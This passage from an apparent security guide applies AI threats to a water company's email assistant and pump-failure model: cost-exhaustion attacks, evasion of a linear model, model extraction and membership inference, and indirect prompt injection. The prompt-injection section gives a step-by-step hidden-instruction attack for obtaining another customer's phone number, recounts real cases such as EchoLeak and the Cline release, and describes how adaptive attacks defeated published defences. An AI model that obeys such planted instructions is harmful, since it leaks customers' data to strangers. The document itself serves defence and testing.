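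This protection does not cover flaws in the loaded software. A server with the ShadowMQ flaw would run an attacker's code inside the protected memory, where the customers' data is readable, and its attestation would still be correct. An attacker can still measure cache timing. Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to tap its memory, and the provider can always switch the machine off. Because the water company sends customers' account data to the provider, confidential computing is worth asking about, but only after logins, updates and separate caches.

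### Requests that are cheap to send and expensive to answer

An attacker can also make the component unavailable without touching the data. In November 2026, OffSeq described how outsiders could exhaust the memory of LMDeploy, another inference server, through a function for preparing connections. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes a similar flaw in vLLM's support for one family of image-reading models, which version 0.25.0 fixed. Updates and a closed network protect against these attacks too.

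An attacker can also make a language model do excessive computation without exploiting a software flaw. Serving an ordinary web page takes about the same computation each time, but the computation for a model's answer depends on the length of the input and output, and the sender influences both. Limiting the number of requests is therefore not enough. Agents make this worse because each new run of the model also processes the results of all earlier tool calls. If the first run processes 2,000 input tokens and each further run adds 1,000, two runs process 5,000 input tokens in total and twenty runs process 230,000.

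The water company can calculate how much an email could cost it. In this example, the provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The model runs twice per email, first to request the account record and then to draft the reply. The table compares the costs of a normal email, a huge one, and the most expensive one that sensible limits would allow.

| Tokens | Normal email | Huge email, no limits | Largest email within limits |
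|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Customer's email | 500 | 200,000 | 4,000 |
| Tool call | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Account record | 450 | 450 | 1,000 |
| Draft reply | 300 | 20,000 | 800 |
| Total input, both runs | 4,500 | 403,500 | 12,100 |
| Total output, both runs | 350 | 20,050 | 900 |
| **Cost** | **$0.0125** | **$1.01** | **$0.033** |

The assistant costs $7.50 a day to run at 600 normal emails a day. Without limits, 10,000 huge emails in one night would cost about $10,000, and sending them would cost the attacker almost nothing. The limits reduce this to about $330. A daily budget of $30 caps the loss, but an attacker could use it up with about 900 emails of the maximum size and stop the assistant for the rest of the day.

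The company can reduce this problem by reserving $20 of the budget for addresses that belong to customer accounts, if its mail server checks for forged senders. If four-fifths of normal emails come from these addresses, handling them costs only $6 a day. Strangers could then exhaust only the remaining $10. With a limit of five emails per address per day, an attacker would need to control more than 80 customers' mailboxes to exhaust the reserved $20.

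The gateway enforces all these limits, so a thief who uses the company's key directly with the provider avoids them. Such thefts have left victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). The company therefore needs a second cap at the provider and should test it, since some providers only send a warning when a customer reaches the limit.

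- *Asset:* the availability of the email assistant and the money the company spends on it.
- *Threat:* someone sends very long emails or very many of them, or uses a stolen key.
- *Measure:* the gateway enforces the token limits and allows two runs per email. Before each run it sets aside the highest possible cost from the daily budget, because otherwise hundreds of simultaneous requests could all find the same money unspent. Emails over a limit go to an employee. The provider blocks the key at $40 a day.
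- *Evidence:* a tester lowers both caps to $1 and sends 200 emails of the maximum size at once. The bill must stay below $1, and every email that the assistant did not answer must reach an employee. The tester then repeats the attack with the key alone, from a computer outside the company, and the provider must cut it off.

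## Manipulated inputs and information leaks in predictive models

Logins and closed networks restrict access to the pump model's server, but the server must still accept readings from unstaffed pumping stations. An intruder at a station can use that connection to send readings that look normal but produce the wrong score. This is an evasion attack, which changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Unlike data poisoning, it does not change the model. A model can also leak information, because anyone who sees enough of its outputs may learn how it works or what data it was trained on.

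### Small changes that add up

Input validation checks the format and range of each value. The program in front of the pump model already does this, but it checks each reading separately, whereas the model combines them all.

Suppose the pump model is linear, the simplest kind, and uses 200 readings per pump: the last 50 minutes from each of four sensors. The software first standardises each reading, so that 0 is the usual average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The model then multiplies each reading *x* by a weight *w* and adds a constant *b*:

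raw score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀₀x₂₀₀ + b

The formula 1 / (1 + exp(−raw score)) converts this into the score between 0 and 1 that the maintenance software receives.

An attacker who changes each reading by at most *e* can shift the raw score by at most

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₂₀₀|)

To lower the score by this maximum, the attacker reduces every reading with a positive weight by *e* and raises every reading with a negative weight by *e*. If all the weights have size 0.1, their sizes add up to 20, and *e* = 0.1 lowers the score by 2. That could move a raw score from +1 (a 73% probability of failure) to −1 (27%). Each reading changes by only a tenth of a standard deviation, far less than it varies on an ordinary day. A range check strict enough to reject the altered readings would also reject most genuine ones.

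Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the raw score by only about 0.14. A model can therefore pass a test with noisy readings and still be easy to fool deliberately.

The company opens a work order when a pump's score exceeds 0.8, which corresponds to a raw score of about 1.39. The attack can therefore suppress the work order for any pump with a true score between 0.8 and 0.97.

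| True raw score | True score | Score after the attack | Work order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | None either way |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | Suppressed |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 | Suppressed |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | Still opens |

An attacker who has a copy of a neural network can compute its gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each input affects the output. A neural network has no single weight per input, but near the current input the gradient works like a list of weights. The attacker changes the input slightly in the most damaging direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats, keeping the total change within a set limit. According to NIST (2025), researchers demonstrated evasion of linear spam filters in 2004, and two groups independently developed gradient attacks on neural networks in 2013.

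### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about how the model works but may be able to send inputs and see outputs. A grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as the model's design but not its weights. An intruder at a pumping station would start with less information than many black-box attackers, because the model's scores stay at headquarters.

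Keeping a model's weights secret gives limited protection, because an input built to fool one model often fools another trained for the same task. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports a white-box attack on Magika, a model that Gmail uses to recognise the type of an attachment and send it to the right malware scanner. The attack was white-box because Magika was open source and Gmail ran it with the published weights. The researchers fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes in places such as comments, where the changes did not break the file.

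They then tested what would happen if Google kept a retrained version secret. With ten changed bytes, attacks built using one substitute model succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% for attacks built with full knowledge of the real model. But when the attacker trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the success rate approached that of attacks with full knowledge. Nasr and colleagues then developed a stronger defence, which Google has deployed in Gmail. Against it, even a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

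### Making a model harder to fool

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model during training and add the successful attacks to the training data with the correct labels. For the linear pump model, this favours weights with a smaller total size. A model that used 20 strong clues with weights of 0.3 would shift by at most 0.6 under the same attack. However, it would not use any weak evidence of wear in the other 180 readings, which is one reason why robustness can reduce accuracy on normal inputs.

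RobustBench is the most widely used benchmark, and its best-known leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
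| Adversarial training with 20 million extra synthetic images, same network design as the ordinary model | 92.2% | 67.7% |
| Best model: larger network, 300 million extra synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The best model still misclassifies more than a quarter of the attacked images. Its accuracy on normal images is about one percentage point below the ordinary model's, but this gap understates the loss because the ordinary model is a smaller network trained without the extra images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the defended models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. The defended models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of normal accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on a harder dataset with 100 classes. These figures don't carry over directly to pump readings, so the company would have to measure accuracy on both normal and attacked inputs using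 its own data. If adversarial training made the model miss many more real failures, it could do more harm than a rare attacker.

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee. The software makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. If a share *p* of the copies would vote for the winner, no change smaller than a certain distance can alter the result. That distance, called the certified radius, is

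radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance is Euclidean: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a pump with a raw score of +1 and noise of σ = 1, about 76% of the copies vote "fault", so the radius is 0.71. Changing 200 readings by 0.1 each is a distance of 1.41, which lies outside the guarantee, as it should, because that attack works.

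More noise allows a larger certified radius but blurs the input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that a standard smoothed classifier with light noise (σ = 0.25) classified 86.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. It was both correct and certified up to a radius of 0.5 on 57.0% of images, but up to a radius of 1 on none. With heavy noise (σ = 1), it reached a radius of 1 on 19.3% of images, but its normal accuracy fell to 48.0%. Even a radius of 1 is smaller than the distance of 1.74 that attacks on the leaderboard can cover. Choosing the noise separately for each image, as the paper proposes, eases this trade-off but does not remove it.

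Smoothing is also slow for large models. Standard certification with 10,000 noisy copies took 14 seconds per image on one graphics card. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 larger images, with up to 100,000 copies each, takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. The pump model is so small that the extra computing time would hardly matter.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate only bounds the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different answer. The present answer may be wrong and the input may already be manipulated, so it is a mistake to read a certified radius as proof that the input is genuine. For example, if an attacker has already moved the pump's raw score from +1 to −1, the smoothed model answers "no fault" with the same radius of 0.71. Cullen and colleagues also advise keeping certificates from outsiders, who could use them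 to plan an attack.

Other defences check or clean the input. A detector can flag combinations of readings that differ from those in the training data, and a filter can smooth out small fluctuations before the input reaches the model. These defences help against attackers who do not expect them, but an attacker who does can look for a change that both passes the detector and causes a wrong prediction, so a test has to include such an attacker. NIST notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences that stronger attacks later broke. Four of the 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have less than 2% accuracy under attack, and two of those come from papers at major conferences.

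### What ordinary access gives away

Suppose the water company lets neighbouring utilities upload readings to a web page that returns the pump model's score. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard, lists three ways to abuse such access: model extraction, model inversion and membership inference. All three use only the model's visible responses, so an attacker can carry them out without breaking into the system.

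Model extraction produces a copy of the model. The linear pump model has 201 unknowns, the 200 weights and the constant. An attacker can convert each exact score back into a raw score, which gives one equation in these unknowns, and can solve for all of them after 201 suitably chosen queries. Copying a neural network usually takes many more queries and gives only an approximation, because the attacker has to train a new model on the answers. The copy may be commercially valuable, and it lets the attacker prepare evasion attacks with nearly white-box knowledge.

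Coarser outputs make extraction slower. If the page shows only "inspect" or "no action", the attacker has to locate points where the answer changes. Starting from two inputs with different answers, the attacker tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the answer changes, and repeats. Twenty queries locate one point to within a millionth of the original distance, and 200 points determine the boundary, so the attack needs about 4,000 queries. With a rate limit of 20 queries a day, it takes 200 days instead of ten, and the company will have retrained the model twice by then. An attacker with ten accounts would still need only 20 days, so the limit should apply to each verified organisation rather than to each account.

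Model inversion uses a model's outputs to reconstruct what the training data looked like. The attacker starts with an arbitrary input and keeps adjusting it to raise the score for one class. For the pump model, the result would resemble data from a typical failing pump, which reveals little that is confidential. The risk is greater with a face-recognition model in which each class is one person, because the result could resemble that person's face. Rate limits and coarser outputs slow this search too.

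In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. This matters little when the records describe pumps, but it would matter for a model trained only on customers who had fallen behind on their bills, because membership alone would reveal the debt. In a common version of the attack, the attacker trains many "shadow" models, half with the record and half without it, and checks which group the real model's output resembles more.

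*TabPATE* (2026) measured a related leak in models for tabular data that receive private records as context when they make a prediction. Averaged over five datasets, one black-box attack identified 1.4% of the records that were present while wrongly flagging 1% of those that were not. If 100 of 1,000 candidate customers were in the data, the attack would correctly flag one or two of them and wrongly flag about nine others, which is barely better than guessing. Attackers with more access did better, and an average can hide a few unusual records that leak much more. Even so, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that most published attacks produce too many false positives or lose precision when members are realistically rare. One of the best attacks requires training 32 to 256 shadow models. Rate limits offer little protection,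 since several attacks need at most 100 queries per record.

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on membership inference. The training program caps the influence of each record and adds random noise, so that including or removing any one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of exp(ε). With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of members, whatever method it uses and even if the attacker has the model's weights.

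The noise added by differential privacy reduces accuracy, especially in small datasets. The water company has records of so few pump failures that noise hiding any one of them would also obscure what they have in common. Differential privacy is therefore a poor fit for the pump model. It suits a model of customers' debts much better, because the records are more sensitive and there are many more of them. It does not prevent extraction, because an attacker can copy a model trained this way like any other.

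### How often real attackers do this

Most of this research assumes that attackers use mathematical methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) doubted that many do. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved such methods. A security company also gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its detector could not classify confidently. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers used evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

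In a 2021 phishing competition, participants had to evade a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing pages. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, but acknowledge that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

Later work has changed this picture only a little. The Gmail study found a case where computing gradients was easier than disguising the malware from a specialised scanner, but the attackers were researchers working with Google's permission. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues cite real phishing pages as evidence that criminals evade detectors, a point Apruzzese and colleagues had never denied. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026)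 still considers gradient attacks impractical against systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders cannot see or query the model, and features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change each one freely. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more realistic.

The evidence therefore supports the objection about gradients, but evasion itself is common. The lack of recorded incidents is also weaker evidence for pumps than for phishing, because investigators can study a phishing page that gets through, while a suppressed pump warning looks like an ordinary miss by the model.

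An intruder who controls the computer at a pumping station could also deceive the model without gradients, by recording a week of readings while a pump is healthy and replaying them as it wears out. The readings would pass every range check, and the model would correctly give them a low score. The company should defend against this easy attack first.

### How the surrounding system changes an attack

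The rest of a system can make an attack easier or harder, and in Gmail it did both. Gmail sent each attachment to a specialised scanner, so an attacker could avoid a sophisticated malware detector by fooling Magika, the simpler model that chose the scanner. But Gmail also blocked files with names ending in .exe and seemed to send those ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. Nasr and colleagues therefore had to remove the .pdf ending to get their malicious PDF through. Without that ending, the file may not open on the victim's computer, although it did on one version of Linux.

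Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that require many attempts. The final decision depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer has trouble telling which change affected it.

For the pump model, a second vibration sensor would expose a replay, provided it reports to headquarters over its own connection. If both sensors report through the same station computer, the intruder can falsify both. A separate sensor can even reveal small changes, because the attacker has to keep them up until the pump fails. Suppose two correctly calibrated sensors usually differ by 0.3 standard deviations in a given minute. An offset of 0.1 cannot be detected from a single pair of readings, but averaging over the 1,440 minutes of a day reduces independent random differences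 to about 0.01, which makes the offset detectable. An attacker who knows about the second sensor can leave vibration alone and change only the other 150 readings, but this reduces the largest possible shift from 2 to 1.5.

The plausibility rule that opens a work order when vibration exceeds the manufacturer's limit applies to each reading separately, so the effects of 200 small changes cannot add up. A replay defeats the rule if the rule covers only the main sensor, which is a reason to apply it to the second sensor too. The company can also compare the readings with its own switching records, since a replay may show a pump running when the control room had turned it off. All these attacks would do more damage if the company trusted the model enough to cancel routine inspections.

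A requirement for the most important pumps could combine these measures:

- *Asset:* the work orders for the 40 pumps whose failure would affect the most customers.
- *Threat:* an intruder at a pumping station replays old readings or changes current ones by amounts that pass the range checks.
- *Measure:* a second vibration sensor on each of these pumps reports to headquarters over its own connection. A program there opens a work order if the two sensors' daily averages disagree, or if the second sensor exceeds the manufacturer's limit.
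- *Evidence:* before each release, a tester combines healthy readings on the main connection with recorded vibration from 100 worn pumps on the second one. The program must open a work order within 24 hours in every case. The tester then uses the model's weights to make the most damaging changes of 0.1 to the other three sensors' readings, and reports how many work orders disappear. The company records that number as residual risk.

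## Instructions hidden in the text a language model reads

An attacker who falsifies sensor readings can change the pump model's score, but the model still only produces a score. The email assistant's language model is more flexible, so a prompt injection can make it follow a stranger's instructions as if the company had written them.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the model, for example in a chat window. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the model and leaves the text where the system will later read it, such as in an email, a web page or a shared document. The water company's assistant serves the company's employees, so an attack through a customer's email is indirect.

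Attackers can misuse some chatbots without tricking them. In mid-2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link each account to a new email address. The developer Simon Willison, who has written about prompt injection since 2022, thinks this hardly counts as an example, because the bot had the power to do what the hackers asked.

### One email from arrival to reply

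Suppose someone wants the phone number of a former partner and knows only the address.

1. The attacker emails the water company an ordinary question about a bill. Below it, in white letters on a white background, is a paragraph that reads like an internal notice. It states that the bill belongs to the account at the former partner's address and that the reply should confirm the phone number on file.
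2. The mail server finds no malware, because there is none. The assistant's software extracts the text, including the white letters, and places it after the company's standing instructions.
3. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Because the notice resembles an instruction from the company, the model generates a tool call for the former partner's account.
4. The company's software executes the call. Its database login cannot change accounts, but it can read all of them.
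5. The model drafts a polite reply that includes the phone number.
6. An employee who checks hundreds of drafts a day sees a fluent answer to a question about a bill, and sends it.

The company should not count on the employee to notice the mistake. In a study that Willison describes, Anthropic had 1,053 paid developers work with its coding agent, which asked them to approve its actions. Partway through, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. The employee may do better, since reading a draft takes more thought than clicking a button and Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative to such approvals.

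An injection can also come from the company's own database. A former tenant could leave malicious text in the field for directions to the meter, and the assistant would read it when the next tenant asks an ordinary question. The security company Blue41 found a similar flaw at the online bank Bunq. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes how a tester sent a customer €0.02 with a crafted payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could show the customer a convincing phishing message.

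### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers solved a similar problem, SQL injection, with parameterised queries. The program first sends the database a command with a blank in it, such as "find the account whose name is ___", and then sends the name separately. By then the database has determined what the command does, so it only compares the name with the names in its table. This works for every input, including new kinds of attack.

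David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns against treating the two attacks as the same problem. It points out that a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so there may never be an equivalent of SQL's parameterised query.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program tricked into using its access for someone who lacks it. In the example above, the assistant can read the former partner's account and the attacker cannot. Developers can fix a conventional program by making it check whom each request is for. A language model has no reliable way to make that check, so David C advises developers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can use. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining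 risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

Chat software tags each part of the input to show whether it comes from the operator, the user or the model's own earlier reasoning. According to Willison's summary, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that models rely more on a passage's style than on its tags to identify its source. A model may therefore treat data as a command if it looks enough like one. Text in the user's part that imitated the model's reasoning could override the model's training. When the researchers reworded such passages to change the style but keep the meaning, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 61% to 10%.

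### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak this data without the employee clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search added the attacker's email to the model's input, together with internal documents. The email's instructions led the model to include an image in its answer, with confidential details written into the image's web address. The employee's program loaded the image automatically, which sent those details to the attacker.

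Microsoft had three defences in place, and all of them failed. A filter for prompt injections missed the email because the email was worded like a business request to a human colleague. The other two defences failed because of ordinary programming oversights. A rule that removed outside links did not cover one way of writing them. Another rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any address on request.

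Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It targeted a real product, but only researchers carried it out. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database lists it at 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes. The Spanish record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), classifies it as "command injection", a category that predates language models.

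In January 2026, Willison reported a similar leak in the email program Superhuman, which allowed images from a Google address that also hosts forms. Injected instructions made Superhuman's assistant submit the contents of dozens of private emails to the attacker's form. In an attack called ShadowLeak, a hidden passage in an email made ChatGPT's research agent send out data from the user's inbox. The request left from the provider's servers, so it might not appear in the victim's network logs.

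If the water company's employees used a program that loads images in drafts, such an attack could leak account data as soon as someone opened the draft, before they could reject it.

### The Cline case of February 2026

The developers of Cline, an AI coding tool, used an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, its title became part of the agent's input, and the agent could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a carefully worded title could make the agent install a package containing an attacker's code. The sorting job had no access to Cline's publishing keys, but it shared stored files with the nightly release job, which had access to them. An attacker could plant code in those files for the release job to run.

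According to Willison, Cline did not act promptly on Khan's report. On February 17, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI assistant, alongside Cline. The release was available for about eight hours. Cline then published a clean version and revoked the token. According to The Hacker News (2026), Cline also changed how it logs in to publish releases, and Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations on February 17.

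This is probably the most serious public case of 2026 in which real attackers succeeded through prompt injection, though the evidence for the injection itself is indirect. Khan had tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's repository, and one security company, in a report listed in the AI Incident Database, calls the tampering with stored files "suspected". The damage was small because the attacker chose a harmless program. The attacker could have used the same access to deliver password-stealing malware, as happened with LiteLLM.

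The $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October was far larger and also involved an internal AI tool. But *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes hijacked computers and stolen credentials and does not mention prompt injection. Criminals appear to want to use the technique more. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that they are developing tools for it, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

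### Marking, training and filtering

**Marking untrusted text.** The software around the model can show it which text came from outside. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) tested three ways to do this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The simplest puts a symbol before and after the outside text and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. The second replaces every space in that text with a special character, so that each word is marked. The third encodes the whole text in a scheme such as base64, which capable models can read.

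More than half of the attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded when the text was not marked. Putting symbols at the beginning and end of the text cut the rate by about half, putting marks between all words reduced it to 3.1% when the task was to summarise a document, and encoding the text reduced it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5, but not GPT-4, worse at its normal tasks. All the attacks were variations on one simple demand to answer with a certain keyword.

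An attacker who knows the marker can imitate it, so the software should remove that character from incoming text before adding its own markers. Google tried inserting a marker every eight characters in emails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that this worked mainly by breaking attack phrases into unfamiliar tokens. The markers may therefore have done little to help the model distinguish trusted text from untrusted text.

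Developers can train a model to rank instructions by giving it examples in which an email or web page contradicts the operator and rewarding it for following the operator. StruQ, one such method, is the closest imitation of a parameterised query. It puts instructions and data into separate, specially marked parts of the input and trains the model to follow only the part marked as instructions. But the separation still depends on what the model has learned.

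**Filtering.** A second, usually smaller model can check incoming text for injections and block anything suspicious. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of the water company's 600 daily emails, employees would have to answer six more by hand each day, which is manageable. Missed injections are a harder problem. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

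### What happens when attackers adapt

Most developers of these defences tested them on fixed sets of known attacks. As with predictive models, a fair test needs an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the defences mainly targeted jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output for themselves, and the rest covered prompt injection.

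The researchers used four kinds of attack. The first computed gradients, as in attacks on image classifiers. In the second, a language model proposed attacks and was trained further on the ones that worked. The third was an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly altered the most successful attempts. The fourth was an online competition with over 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they expected to work best.

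| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% of the cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Over 90% |
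| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On known attacks, the rates had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Many of the successful attacks presented the malicious task as a step that company policy required before the user's request, like the notice in the email to the water company. Such text looks harmless by itself, so a filter that blocked it would also block many honest messages. On a selection of the tasks, the automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time.

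These rates are for a strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues allowed large amounts of computation, and in the search against the filters, the attacker saw each filter's confidence score after every attempt. Someone who emails the water company sees only the replies that employees send. But an attacker who guesses which model the company uses could build a similar assistant and practise on that. The defences are cheap and stop careless attackers, so the company should still use them, but it cannot treat a low success rate for known attacks as proof of security.

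### Results for models released in 2026

Leading models have become much harder to mislead with hidden instructions. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the company's "least prompt injectable model yet", and pointed to its system card, the report in which a laboratory describes its tests of a new model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also has a short section on prompt injection. Willison thinks the laboratories' training against injections appears effective.

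Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The models were running in Anthropic's coding tool with "auto mode", in which a separate model checks actions before they run, so the result applies to the models and this check together. Even if the attacks had been chosen at random, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. Willison would like more independent confirmation.

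A public challenge tested a situation closer to the water company's. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and had written rules against acting on such requests. About 6,000 attempts failed. However, there was never a good reason for that assistant to reveal the secret, so a flat prohibition was enough. The water company's assistant must include account data in replies every day, so the model has to determine whose data belongs in which reply.

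Other attacks still worked in 2026. In July, Ayush Paul described how a web page posing as a login check had led Claude's chat assistant to reveal a user's name, home city and employer, one letter at a time, by opening a series of links. Anthropic blocked this attack by stopping its page-fetching tool from opening links on the pages it had fetched. In August, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. The agent unpacked an archive and then ran a harmless-looking command that loaded a malicious file from it. Because the agent never followed a hidden instruction, this was not strictly a prompt injection, and a test for injections could miss it.

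David C's argument therefore still holds where it concerns guarantees, since nobody has built a language model that separates instructions from data as reliably as a database does. But it would be wrong to infer that most attacks on the best current models succeed. The water company can use marking and filtering and choose a model that resists injections well, but it needs to measure the result on its own assistant:

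- *Asset:* the account data of every customer other than the one who wrote the email.
- *Threat:* text in an email or an account field leads the model to request another customer's record or put it in a draft.
- *Measure:* the software removes the marker character from incoming text, then marks every word of the email and of all fields that customers can fill in. A filter checks the same text, and anything it flags goes to an employee without passing through the model.
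- *Evidence:* a tester sends emails that contain the marker and confirms from the logs that the software removed it. A second tester, who knows the standing instructions, the marker and the filter, then spends three days trying to get another customer's data into a draft. The company records every success as residual risk and repeats the test whenever the provider changes the model.

The first test has a clear pass or fail, but the second only measures how hard the assistant was to mislead when it was tested. The company therefore also has to limit what a misled model can access.

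## Limiting the damage a misled language model can do

A careful designer assumes that some injections will succeed and that the model will then generate whatever the attacker wants. The damage depends on what the surrounding software does with that text. Safeguards in ordinary software apply the same rule every time, so an attacker cannot use persuasive wording to get an exception. David C therefore puts these safeguards ahead of attempts to keep malicious text away from the model.

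### Privileges that drop to those of the writer

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a language model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger may not browse the water company's customer database, so a model may not do so while reading a stranger's email. While reading a customer's email, it may open only that customer's account.

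The email assistant breaks this rule because its database login can read every account. If it followed the rule, a hidden notice might still lead the model to request the former partner's account, but the software would deny the request because the email came from someone else.

If the model reads texts by several people, it should keep only the privileges they all share. A customer who sends an email and a former tenant who left a note about the meter share almost no privileges, so the software should leave the note out of the model's input. The software also has to verify who wrote each text, which for email means checking for forged senders.

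*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a quick check for the risk of data theft. An agent is dangerous if it can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, though a misled agent could still do other harm, such as deleting files. The email assistant has all three, but an employee must approve what it sends.

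### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the similar principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so each of their six patterns makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

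| Pattern | What it permits | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Injections in the results | Developers must foresee every action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside data | Extra tool calls | The plan cannot change with what the agent finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model run reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | One document affecting how the system treats the others | The task must split up by document |
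| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles outside text only as a named variable, while a model without tools reads it | Outside text reaching the model with tools | New instructions in the text have no effect, even legitimate ones |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program before any outside data arrives | Steps that are not in the program | The model must foresee every case |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message before the model writes the answer | Instructions in that message shaping the answer | The answer may miss details of the question |

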